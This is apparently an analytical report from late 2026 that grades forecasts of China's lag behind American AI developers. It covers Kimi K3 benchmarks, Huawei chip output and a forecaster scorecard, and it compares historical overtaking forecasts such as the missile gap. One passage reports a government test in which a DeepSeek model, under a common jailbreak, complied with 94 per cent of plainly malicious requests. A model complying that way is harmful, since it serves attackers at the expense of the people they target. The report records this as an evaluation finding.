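The scenario's six-month lag matches CAISI's July result for GLM-5.2 and is slightly longer than scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3. The figures are not directly comparable, because the scenario's lag is behind the American company's best models, which may include unreleased ones, while CAISI and scaling01 compared public releases.

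The scenario's account of Chinese politics has not come true. In it, China's leader starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Companies begin sharing their discoveries, almost half of the country's compute goes to a collective led by DeepCent, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to a secure site at a nuclear power station. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes nearly the reverse, with dozens of Chinese companies building competitive models and competing as fiercely with each other as with foreign rivals. Lambert notes that Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI in July, which would be unusual for a government gathering its research into one secret project.

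This affects the scenario's later forecasts more than its figure for mid-2026. *AI 2027* puts DeepCent two months behind in autumn 2027, after Chinese companies have pooled their chips. The follow-up essay, *Why America Wins*, gives the lag in the same scenario as three to six months through 2028. If Chinese companies stay within six months through 2027 without pooling their chips, the scenario will have underestimated what they can do separately.

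The forecasters graded their own predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Growth in compute was mostly on schedule. They had predicted a score of 85 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5. They had also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals, but found a lead of zero to two months. They did not grade their prediction of China's lag.

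In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the forecasters calculated that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Anthropic's date for transformative AI, 2028, is therefore at the early end of that range.

Progress has since looked closer to the original scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI makes AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's October estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was also 1.9, though the two figures measure different things and the match is partly luck. The forecasters' *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their expected dates slightly earlier.

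### Huawei's output

McGuire's forecast of December 2025 has held up well so far. Epoch AI's later estimate, last updated in September 2026, puts Huawei's computing power in 2026 at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. That is closer to McGuire's high case, which Anthropic quoted, than to the median case of 2 per cent.

Huawei doesn't publish its output, so this comparison is between two estimates. IFP's range for the same year is less than half of Epoch AI's figure. But all of these estimates put Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* quotes Jensen Huang as saying that China was "right behind us" and "very, very close", which was wrong if he meant the supply of chips.

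The forecast that controls would push Chinese customers towards Huawei has held up better. In the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by advertised performance, mainly because official Nvidia sales had paused. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, released in June, entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of June, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This shows that a model trained on Chinese chips can attract many users, though popularity on a marketplace also depends on price.

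Scale is still China's weakness. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

### The Kimi K3 episode

Days before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek* reports that Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind brought up this line after the launch and argued that the whole Western consensus, from export controls to data centre spending, rested on the assumption that computing power determines capability.

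Moonshot had only about 300 employees, but its K3 model did well in its first tests. K3 came second on an index from the testing company Vals AI and third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came first in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see.

The next day Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead*, said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". It cited the front-end result and K3's place above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, at a 40 per cent lower price. But Opus 4.8 had not been Anthropic's best model since June, and front-end coding is a narrow skill. Axios itself noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were building newer models that could regain some of the lead. The evidence supported only the claim that the lead had become much smaller.

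Lambert's estimate was better. He wrote that the gap, which had been put at a debated six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five. That fits scaling01's estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's scale. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said K3 matched the best public models of early 2026 in long coding sessions. This implies about the same lag, although Ball had a reason to play K3 down because OpenAI loses customers to cheap open-weight models.

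A week after the launch, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published the joint test in which K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, against 76.2 for the leading American models. They also tested the models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. They report that K3 could complete the whole attack, but did so in only one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven.

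Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only a few of their usual tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network also had no defenders. Still, a gap of 44 points is too large for these limits to explain, and hacking is one of the abilities that governments care about most.

SemiAnalysis's claim was correct if read strictly, since two American companies had better models on the main general index. But K3 came much closer to them than "too compute poor" suggests. Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, responded that a very talented small team and strong research had made up for much of the shortage, and that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad. If so, they had access to more compute than a count of the chips in China implies.

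Moonshot also lacked the compute to serve everyone who wanted K3, and had to pause new subscriptions within days. Somaia had allowed for this, arguing that a small company could find a cheap way to train a top model and still lack the money to run it for customers. Lambert thinks weak demand had previously helped Chinese developers by letting them put more of their chips into training, an advantage they lose when a model becomes popular.

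Lambert also thought K3 should make people consider an outright Chinese lead more likely, because Chinese companies were getting more out of each dollar and chip. Moonshot reported that K3 turned compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, partly by activating only 16 of the model's 896 specialised sub-networks at a time. But K2 was a year old, and Amodei estimates that methods across the industry improve about fourfold a year, so by that estimate Moonshot's gain was no faster than normal. Lambert acknowledges that catching up may be cheaper than inventing the next approach, and he still expects American companies to make the best models.

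### August to December 2026

By mid-September K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released stronger models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The fall looks worse than it was because one company can hold several places on the index.

Chinese companies kept releasing models too. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August with better coding and agent skills, and DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash by October. On 23 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which placed fourth on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot's best model had gone from third to ninth and back to fourth in just over three months, while the AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability had "broadly held" over roughly the same period. Rankings from a single day could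 therefore exaggerate how far ahead either country was.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best test of how quickly China can match a sudden American advance. In December the AI Security Institute found the Chinese model K3.1 Pro about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, the version from June. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as the preview, K3.1 Pro matched the preview's hacking ability within about six and a half months of the preview's announcement, or eight months after Anthropic's staff first had access to it.

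scaling01's forecast that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview overall in March 2027 is still open. The hacking result suggests they may do so sooner, though hacking is only one ability.

State of AI predicted that a Chinese lab would take first place on a major general leaderboard, but none had done so when the prediction expired in October. K3 came close, but it never passed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, and its win in front-end coding did not count under the rules. In late November, Gul still described the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

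Gul thinks it may be a mistake to watch for a single Chinese champion, because different Chinese companies could each take the lead in one field, as ByteDance arguably has in AI video with Seedance. Such leads would matter commercially, but a lead in video would not give China the advantage in research or warfare that Anthropic worries about.

### The scorecard

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast or claim | Record by December 2026 | Verdict |
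|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | 2017 | US leads for five years, then China catches up "extremely quickly" | US still ahead after nine years, by months | Right on the five years, wrong so far on the rest |
| Schmidt | May 2024 | US two to three years ahead | Longest measured lag was 14 months | Wrong |
| Schmidt | November 2024 | US behind China | China behind throughout | Wrong |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans, most likely in 2026–2027 | Not yet | Undecided |
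| Amodei | January 2025 | Several US companies have millions of chips | Google alone has about five million H100-equivalents | Right |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Few companies will be able to make good reasoning models | Many can, including several in China | Wrong |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | China has 12 per cent of world AI compute in mid-2026 | About 10 per cent, without rented chips | Right, or slightly high |
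| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | China about six months behind in mid-2026 | Four to six months | Right |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | China starts pooling its compute in mid-2026 | Dozens of companies compete | Wrong |
| State of AI | October 2025 | Chinese lab takes first place on a major general leaderboard | K3 peaked at third on the Artificial Analysis index | Wrong |
| McGuire | December 2025 | Huawei makes 2–4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 | Just under 4 per cent | Right, on current estimates |
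| SemiAnalysis | July 2026 | Chinese developers too short of compute to truly reach the frontier | Close behind, but not level | Right so far, on a strict reading |
| Axios | July 2026 | US lead gone | K3 four to five months behind | Wrong |
| Lambert | July 2026 | Gap of three to five months | 4.4–5.3 months on Epoch AI's scale | About right |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Chinese models match Mythos Preview in March 2027 | Probably matched in hacking by October 2026 | Undecided |

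The table covers too few forecasts to show who forecasts best. Several of the forecasts that did well did little more than describe the situation when they were made, which is easier than predicting a date two or three years away.

### What this does to the 2028 forecast

Anthropic's claim that the compute gap is widening has gained more support than any other part of its argument. Epoch AI found in April that the share of the world's AI compute owned by Chinese companies had fallen, and it expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia by 2028 unless Huawei can get foreign memory.

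Anthropic also wrote that Chinese developers lack the revenue to pay for the compute they need. In October Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. The estimate supports Anthropic's claim, but it also means a shortage of money would hold Chinese companies back even if the United States lifted the controls.

The evidence of smuggling also supports Anthropic, because if about a third of China's compute came in illegally, stricter enforcement could affect a large part of the supply. But by the earlier formula, removing that third would lengthen the lag by less than two months, much less than Anthropic hopes to gain.

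The idea that more compute turns into a growing lead has lost some support. With the United States holding 72 per cent of the compute and China 10, the formula would put China about eight months behind if both had equally good methods, but the July measurements put the lag at four to six months. AI was speeding up American research during 2026, yet the lag did not grow on any of the repeated measurements expressed in months, and on CAISI's it fell from eight to six. Anthropic can reply that distillation and smuggled chips hid the effect. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag stays the same, if both countries speed up. Compounding may still happen, but there was no clear sign of it in 2026.

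Anthropic was wrong about open models. In May it wrote that Chinese companies seemed to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models to themselves. Two months later Moonshot announced K3 as an open-weight model, and Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models closed, promised to publish the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8. Restrictions on access to American models will therefore limit foreign users' options less than Anthropic's paper implied.

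The second scenario's forecast of a near-tie looks plausible, because Chinese models were already only a few months behind in 2026. The evidence that China would overtake the United States is much weaker. K3's developer, a small Chinese company, got close to the frontier with far less money than its American rivals, which is a reason to take the possibility more seriously than in 2025. But no Chinese model has led a major general ranking, and K3's reported efficiency gain is far too small to offset a sevenfold disadvantage in compute.

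Nobody can yet test the forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead, because the United States has adopted only part of what Anthropic asked for. It restricted foreign data centres in November 2026, but it had also licensed H200 sales to China that year. Anthropic called 2026 the likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. The measured lags show no breakaway so far, and the new restrictions came too late to have caused one.

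## How did earlier forecasts that a rival would overtake fare?

Since the 1950s, Americans have several times expected a foreign rival to overtake them in a technology or in economic size. Five of these forecasts are specific enough to check. The least accurate overestimated the number of Soviet missiles by a factor of at least 35. Another, about Chinese AI research, came true years early.

### The missile gap

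In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched the first two satellites that autumn. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build, although they could see little of its factories and bases.

In the August 1958 National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in service by 1961, or 1962 at the latest. They explained in a footnote that they had picked the number arbitrarily to measure what Soviet industry could do, not to estimate what the Soviet Union would build. They also acknowledged having no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy the missiles. The following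 year, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

By February 1960 the agencies had changed their method and were estimating how many missiles Soviet leaders would want. They calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers to be very sure of crippling American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. Building a force that large by mid-1961 would have required a crash programme, and the agencies saw no sign of one, so they estimated 140 to 200 for that date. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* called this judgement about Soviet goals the "critical feature" of the estimate. Air Force intelligence dissented because it believed that the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority and would have 880 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1964.

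Parkinson and Potter, in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history declassified in 2011, compare these projections with the number of launchers that later analysis established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint estimate, February 1960 | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

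The agencies had seen the Soviet Union keep testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed it would deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 used supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, and it needed enormous support facilities. Soviet leaders probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

Soviet boasting also misled the analysts. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, said that mass production of missiles had begun, and CIA papers that year reported this as fact. Yet by April 1960 an American working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only the known test range. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, estimated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had found signs of work on that scale. The Air Force concluded that the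 searchers had missed the evidence. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap a major issue in the 1960 presidential election.

Satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, largely settled the question of Soviet missile strength. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) cut the estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers and projected 75 to 125 for mid-1963. The actual number was 91. This time the agencies had estimated how long it would take to finish each launch complex they believed was under construction, and they were forecasting less than two years ahead.

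The Soviet Union did overtake the United States in the number of ICBM launchers, but much later than forecasters in the late 1950s had predicted. A later American intelligence estimate, published by the U.S. State Department, put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. The National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972) put it at 1,527 in October 1972, when the United States had 1,054.

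### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason by logical inference, run many operations in parallel and understand ordinary language. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that the United States could lose its lead in computing. They based this warning mainly on the project and Japan's record in other industries. That record was a good reason to worry, since Japanese companies were already taking the memory-chip market from American ones. In 1986 they passed American companies in total chip sales.

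The warning helped to change American policy. The Pentagon's research agency started a Strategic Computing programme and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade, and American companies set up a joint research venture in Texas.

The Japanese project produced working parallel computers but no commercial success. Its engineers had committed to specialised machines for logic programming, but mass-produced general-purpose processors improved so quickly that the specialised hardware lost its advantage. When the project ended in 1992, the ministry offered the software free to anyone. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that Japan had the money and the engineers, but they gave too much weight to a government's published goals when nobody yet knew whether the method would work.

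### China's economy in 2028

In December 2020 the Centre for Economics and Business Research (CEBR), a British consultancy, forecast that China's economy would overtake America's in 2028. The comparison was in dollars, and the date was five years earlier than CEBR had forecast a year before (Burden, 2020). The consultancy changed the date because China had come through the first year of the pandemic better than the West.

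Arab News' *China projected to overtake US as world's biggest economy in 2028* (2020) gives the assumed Chinese growth rate as 5.7 per cent a year, which would not have been enough on its own for China to overtake. China's economy was about 70 per cent of the size of America's in 2020. If it grew by 5.7 per cent a year and America's by 2 per cent, it would reach about 93 per cent by 2028. To close the remaining gap, China's currency had to strengthen or its prices had to rise faster than those in the United States.

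China's economy instead shrank relative to America's in dollar terms, from about three-quarters of its size in 2021 to less than two-thirds in 2024. China still grew faster after adjusting for inflation, but American prices rose much more and the yuan fell against the dollar. Long lockdowns and a property slump also slowed Chinese growth. CEBR moved its forecast date to 2030 in December 2021 and to 2036 a year later. The original deadline has not passed, but to meet it China would have had to outgrow the United States by about 12 per cent a year from the 2024 level.

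The result also depends on the measure. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its economy passed America's in the mid-2010s.

### The most-cited AI papers

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle made a similar forecast about AI research in March 2019, but it proved too cautious. In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, Cady and Etzioni ranked each year's papers by citations and fitted straight lines to each country's share of the most-cited ones over the previous five years. The lines crossed in 2020 for the top 10 per cent of papers and in 2025 for the top 1 per cent.

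China passed the United States in the top 10 per cent of most-cited AI papers in 2019, according to a count by Nikkei and Elsevier (Free Malaysia Today, *China trounces US in AI research output and quality*, 2023). By 2022, Chinese papers in the top 1 per cent outnumbered American ones two to one (Shukla, *China publishes 1% more of most-cited scientific papers on AI than others*). Etzioni and a colleague had by then changed the year they expected China to pass the United States in the top 1 per cent from 2025 to 2023 (*Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, 2023).

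China may already have been ahead when the forecast came out. In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that China overtook the United States in the top 1 per cent of papers in 2018. They used a different definition of AI from Cady and Etzioni, and only 29 per cent of the papers fell under both definitions. They also handled ties differently and left out papers with both Chinese and American authors. Cady and Etzioni identified countries partly by web addresses, counting every institution with a .com or .edu address as American. Together, these differences in method moved the date by seven years, which is also the time between the newest papers in the forecast and its deadline.

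More recent data mostly confirm the Chinese lead. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) gives China about 48 per cent of high-impact AI papers in 2025 and the United States 13 to 14 per cent, though "high-impact" may not mean the top 1 per cent. The two countries are closer among the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, which make up only about 0.04 per cent of that year's total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 46 with American authors and 41 with authors in mainland China. It also lists 15 with authors in Hong Kong, which Cady and Etzioni counted as Chinese, so China could be ahead on their definition, depending on how many papers had authors in both Hong Kong and the mainland.

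China's lead in papers did not give it the best models. One reason is that companies now do much of the important work and publish less of it. Stanford HAI found that industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, but companies working without outside partners wrote only six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 17 for 2021. China's lead also did not extend to every field of AI. Murdick and colleagues found that China had passed the United States in computer vision by 2017, but had not done so by 2019 in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots.

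### The 2021 commission

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired, published its final report in March 2021. It warned that China could surpass the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade if current trends did not change. The commission based this judgement on China's talent, resources and ambition, and did not use a formula or an agreed test of who was leading.

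In late 2026 most measurements put Chinese models some months behind, but the decade ends in 2031, so the forecast could still prove right or wrong. The trends did change, partly because Washington acted on some of the commission's recommendations. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead in chipmaking and to work with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. The controls of October 2022 and the later agreements with both countries took a similar approach.

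If China is still behind in 2031, supporters of the commission can say that its warning worked, and critics can say that China was never going to overtake the United States. Anthropic's forecast for 2028 could lead to the same disagreement.

### Recurring errors

Extending a recent trend worked for AI papers and failed for GDP. It worked for AI papers partly because Cady and Etzioni happened to fit their line near the start of a long rise. The same method fails for other periods in Hung's data, where China's share of all AI papers rose from 18 per cent in 2005 to 29 per cent in 2010. A straight line through those points gives 39 per cent for 2015, but the actual share was 17 per cent. A line through 2010 and 2015 gives 5 per cent for 2020, when the actual share was 21 per cent.

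Forecasters also gave too much weight to single events. The Soviet launches of 1957 set off alarm about Soviet missiles, and one year of the pandemic led to a five-year change in the date when China's GDP was forecast to overtake that of the United States.

Forecasters can recognize that a rival may not do everything it could and still overestimate what it will do. By 1960 the missile analysts were estimating Soviet intentions, but they inferred these from what a sensible planner ought to want, and their estimates were still far too high. The forecasts that China would import millions of H200 chips in 2026 had a similar weakness, because the forecasters assumed that Beijing would want as many as Washington allowed. The better method, used in 1961, was to count what was already under construction. Estimates of Huawei's output that start from the supply of memory take a similar approach today.

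An accurate count of one thing can still mislead about which country leads in AI. China did take the lead in highly cited papers, but the United States still had the best models. Counting chips can mislead in the same way, though compute probably affects a model's quality more directly than the number of papers a country publishes.

Secrecy made the missile estimates less accurate, but it did not always make them too high. In September 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies found that they had been about right on the number of Soviet medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, and that Soviet planners wanted more of these missiles than the agencies had thought. AI is easier to observe in some ways, because outsiders can test China's open-weight models, while U.S. analysts could not test a Soviet SS-6 missile. Smuggled chips, unreleased models and any secret government project are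 much harder to observe, as the missiles were, so estimates of them should have wider margins of error.

Five cases are too few to estimate the odds that a forecast of overtaking will come true. People remember the missile gap and the Fifth Generation because they caused great alarm and little came of them at first, so any list of famous examples will contain too many failed forecasts. The cases also differ greatly. Analysts can eventually count hidden missile launchers, while GDP figures are public but comparing them across countries depends on exchange rates. None of the five involved a technology that, like AI, might speed up its own development.

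In the two cases where a rival did overtake, the Soviet Union could build missiles and China could pay for research without buying anything essential that the United States could withhold. China can't yet make advanced AI chips without such purchases, so these precedents are a better guide to what might happen once it can than to 2028.

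## How can a reader tell a sound forecast from advocacy?

Most people who publish forecasts about Chinese AI have something to gain from the policies they discuss. They often know the most about chips and models, so a reader who ignored them would have few forecasts left. It helps to judge the evidence separately from the person offering it, and to check whether the forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong.

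### What the forecasters stand to gain

American developers mostly charge for access to closed models, while most Chinese developers publish their weights and charge far less. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that developers have built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Anthropic is especially exposed to cheaper competitors. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites an American firm's finding that producing 50 million tokens with Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as with OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. Chip controls make it harder for Chinese companies to serve Anthropic's customers, and they may leave more chips for American buyers when supply is short.

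Nvidia has the opposite interest, since China once provided at least a fifth of its data-centre revenue. Hugging Face benefits when people use the open-weight models it hosts. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in 2026 that China could catch up with American developers that year.

Officials have policies to defend, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, has used both Chinese strength and Chinese weakness to argue for controls. In early 2025, he and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, responded to DeepSeek's success by asking the government to consider restricting Nvidia's H20, according to the committee. They wrote that DeepSeek's model had made extensive use of that chip, although DeepSeek trained R1 on a different one, the H800. That July, Moolenaar called the return of H20 sales a threat to American leadership, according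 to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). In a December letter about the H200, which the committee published as *Moolenaar* (2025), he credited the controls with keeping Chinese chip production far behind.

These positions are compatible, because a Chinese company can build a good model on American chips while Chinese factories make poor chips. But if Moolenaar recommends controls whether the news from China is good or bad, a reader can learn very little about China from his recommendation.

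### Conclusions drawn from Kimi K3

People used the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 to argue for several policies. David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, used it to argue for light regulation. In June he had estimated that the American lead was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The day after the launch, he pointed to K3's first place in front-end coding and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He blamed bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* interprets his argument as a response to Anthropic, which five weeks earlier had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

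Michael Kratsios instead blamed banned chips and distillation, which would be a reason to enforce the controls more strictly. He published no evidence, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, as Stan reports in *White House* (2026). Other officials wanted to keep Chinese models out of the United States. Zhang (2026) reports in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* that K3 revived earlier attempts at a de facto ban, and that opponents worried about American companies that rely on cheap Chinese models. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes the same argument in Silicon Valley. Beijing considered restricting exports of its own AI and chip technology, as Yang (2026) reports in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs*.

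K3's test scores can't show which of these policies is better. Anthropic's proposal was too recent to have slowed any American company, so K3 is no evidence of what such a law would do. If Moonshot did use banned chips, the controls failed to stop it, but Kratsios would still need to estimate how much worse K3 would have been without those chips.

In September, the prospect of a Chinese lead was again used to support opposite causes. Amodei cited it to argue for chip controls that would let democracies slow AI development safely. Two days later, President Trump called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to the Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026).

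### China's replies and Anthropic's reasons

Science and Technology Daily responded to Anthropic's May paper by accusing the company of belittling Chinese developers to make itself look better, using Washington to weaken its rivals, and seeking government help with foreign sales. It cited job advertisements for geopolitical analysts, with salaries of up to $295,000, as evidence of lobbying. The reporters said they were setting aside the merits of Anthropic's proposals. They did not dispute its chip figures or offer their own estimate of the lead.

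Chinese officials responded to Amodei's September essay in similar terms. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, accused him of fearmongering and said such talk would disrupt the global governance of AI and served nobody's interest. The day before, a senior Chinese security official had accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. The commerce ministry had already said the American accusations of distillation had no basis in fact or law. In *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2*, Li (2026) found that officials and state-backed media described the scrutiny of K3 as part of an American effort to contain China.

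Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes several critics of Amodei. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with him, said that technology companies gain from making AI seem powerful and dangerous, because being seen as "strategic infrastructure" raises a company's valuation and makes it harder for new competitors to enter the market. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected to the argument itself, saying that Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over China.

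Anthropic replies to that objection in its May paper that talks on safety have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. It gives no example of a lead that produced a safety agreement. Its main reasons for wanting the lead are political and military. Dictatorships have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic fears that AI will remove this limit. It adds that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview before an American company did, the Chinese government would have been the first to use it to find and combine software flaws.

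Anthropic also argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without enough testing, and that Chinese developers are already less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking method, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

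Anthropic could have both these reasons and the commercial ones. A purely commercial motive explains very well why the company asks the government to promote American AI abroad, but it explains less well why the company proposes a power to block frontier releases, because that power would apply to Anthropic too and includes penalties tied to global revenue.

### Why an interest doesn't refute a claim

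McGuire's estimate of Huawei's output is just as reliable when Anthropic quotes it as when Nvidia does, and Epoch AI's separate estimate supports it. Anthropic also quoted McGuire's high case for Huawei, which someone choosing figures purely for effect would have left out.

A forecaster's interest in the outcome matters more when readers have to rely on the forecaster's judgement or on evidence that only one party holds. Anthropic shows no calculation behind its estimate of a 12-to-24-month lead, and only Anthropic can see the account records behind its distillation figures. Outsiders also cannot check the White House's claim about Moonshot's chips.

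A reader learns more from a statement that could lose the speaker customers than from an endorsement that serves the speaker's interests. Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the controls make a large difference. An American developer with Chinese rivals would be 95 per cent likely to support the controls if they did, and 80 per cent likely if they didn't. Its support multiplies the reader's odds by 95/80, or about 1.2, which raises 50 per cent only to 54. A Chinese executive might be 50 per cent likely to admit to falling behind for lack of chips if the controls made a large difference, and 10 per cent likely if they didn't. That admission multiplies the odds by five, which raises 50 per cent to 83.

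### Why conditional forecasts are hard to score

Anthropic warns that Chinese models will be almost level with American ones in 2028 if the United States fails to act. If the United States does act, the forecast no longer applies, and nobody can judge it right or wrong. If the action works, it also prevents the outcome that would have shown the warning was justified.

It is already unclear whether the condition holds. In 2026 the Commerce Department licensed H200 sales to China but tightened other rules. By August it had clarified when exporters worldwide need a licence to supply buyers from China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and in November it restricted foreign data centres, as Anthropic had asked. The government did act on a strict reading of the condition, but on a looser one it left an important gap open, because Nvidia could still apply to sell H200s.

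Even specialists can lose track of which rules apply. In the August letter described in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), the chairman thanked the department for its clarification and asked it to make clear that a separate rule, on the checks chip factories must carry out, was still in effect. Enforcement can also change how a rule works in practice without changing its text. The H200 rule requires a certificate that the chips will not serve military purposes. According to the committee, Moolenaar wanted officials to enforce this strictly, even if that stopped the exports altogether.

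Vague conditions make it easy to explain away a failed forecast. Amodei wrote in September that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years if "we execute these measures well". If the lead doesn't widen, he can say the government executed them badly. Sacks told Axios that the United States will win if it sticks with Trump's policies, so he could blame a defeat on any departure from them.

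Comparing outcomes under different policies can also mislead. Suppose the American lead under loose controls would be 12 months in some circumstances and four in others, and strict controls always add two months. If Washington tightens the controls only when China is close, observers will see a lead of six months under strict controls and 12 under loose ones. Strict controls will seem to have shortened the lead by six months when they actually lengthened it by two.

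Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public questions, asks for two forecasts on a conditional question, one if the answer to another question is yes and one if it is no. In *Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (2023), volunteers forecast when an early form of general AI will arrive, both if China has a frontier lab before 2026 and if it doesn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true, which is fair to forecasters but leaves the other forecast untested.

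### Three questions that could be settled

Anthropic's claim becomes testable if it includes a measure, a threshold, a date and a policy. The versions below use the Epoch Capabilities Index and count only publicly released models.

| Claim | Policy condition | Measure and threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China overtakes | US rules allow licences to sell China the H200 or a stronger chip throughout 2027 | A Chinese model scores more than one point above every American model on at least 90 days of 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
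| China is a few months behind | Same | China's average lag over 2028, by Epoch AI's method, is above zero and no more than four months | 31 December 2028 |
| The US leads by at least 12 months | By 30 June 2027 the US again refuses such licences by default, and it keeps that policy and the November 2026 data-centre rule through the end of 2027 | No Chinese model comes within one point of the best American score of 31 December 2028 during the following 12 months | 31 December 2029 |

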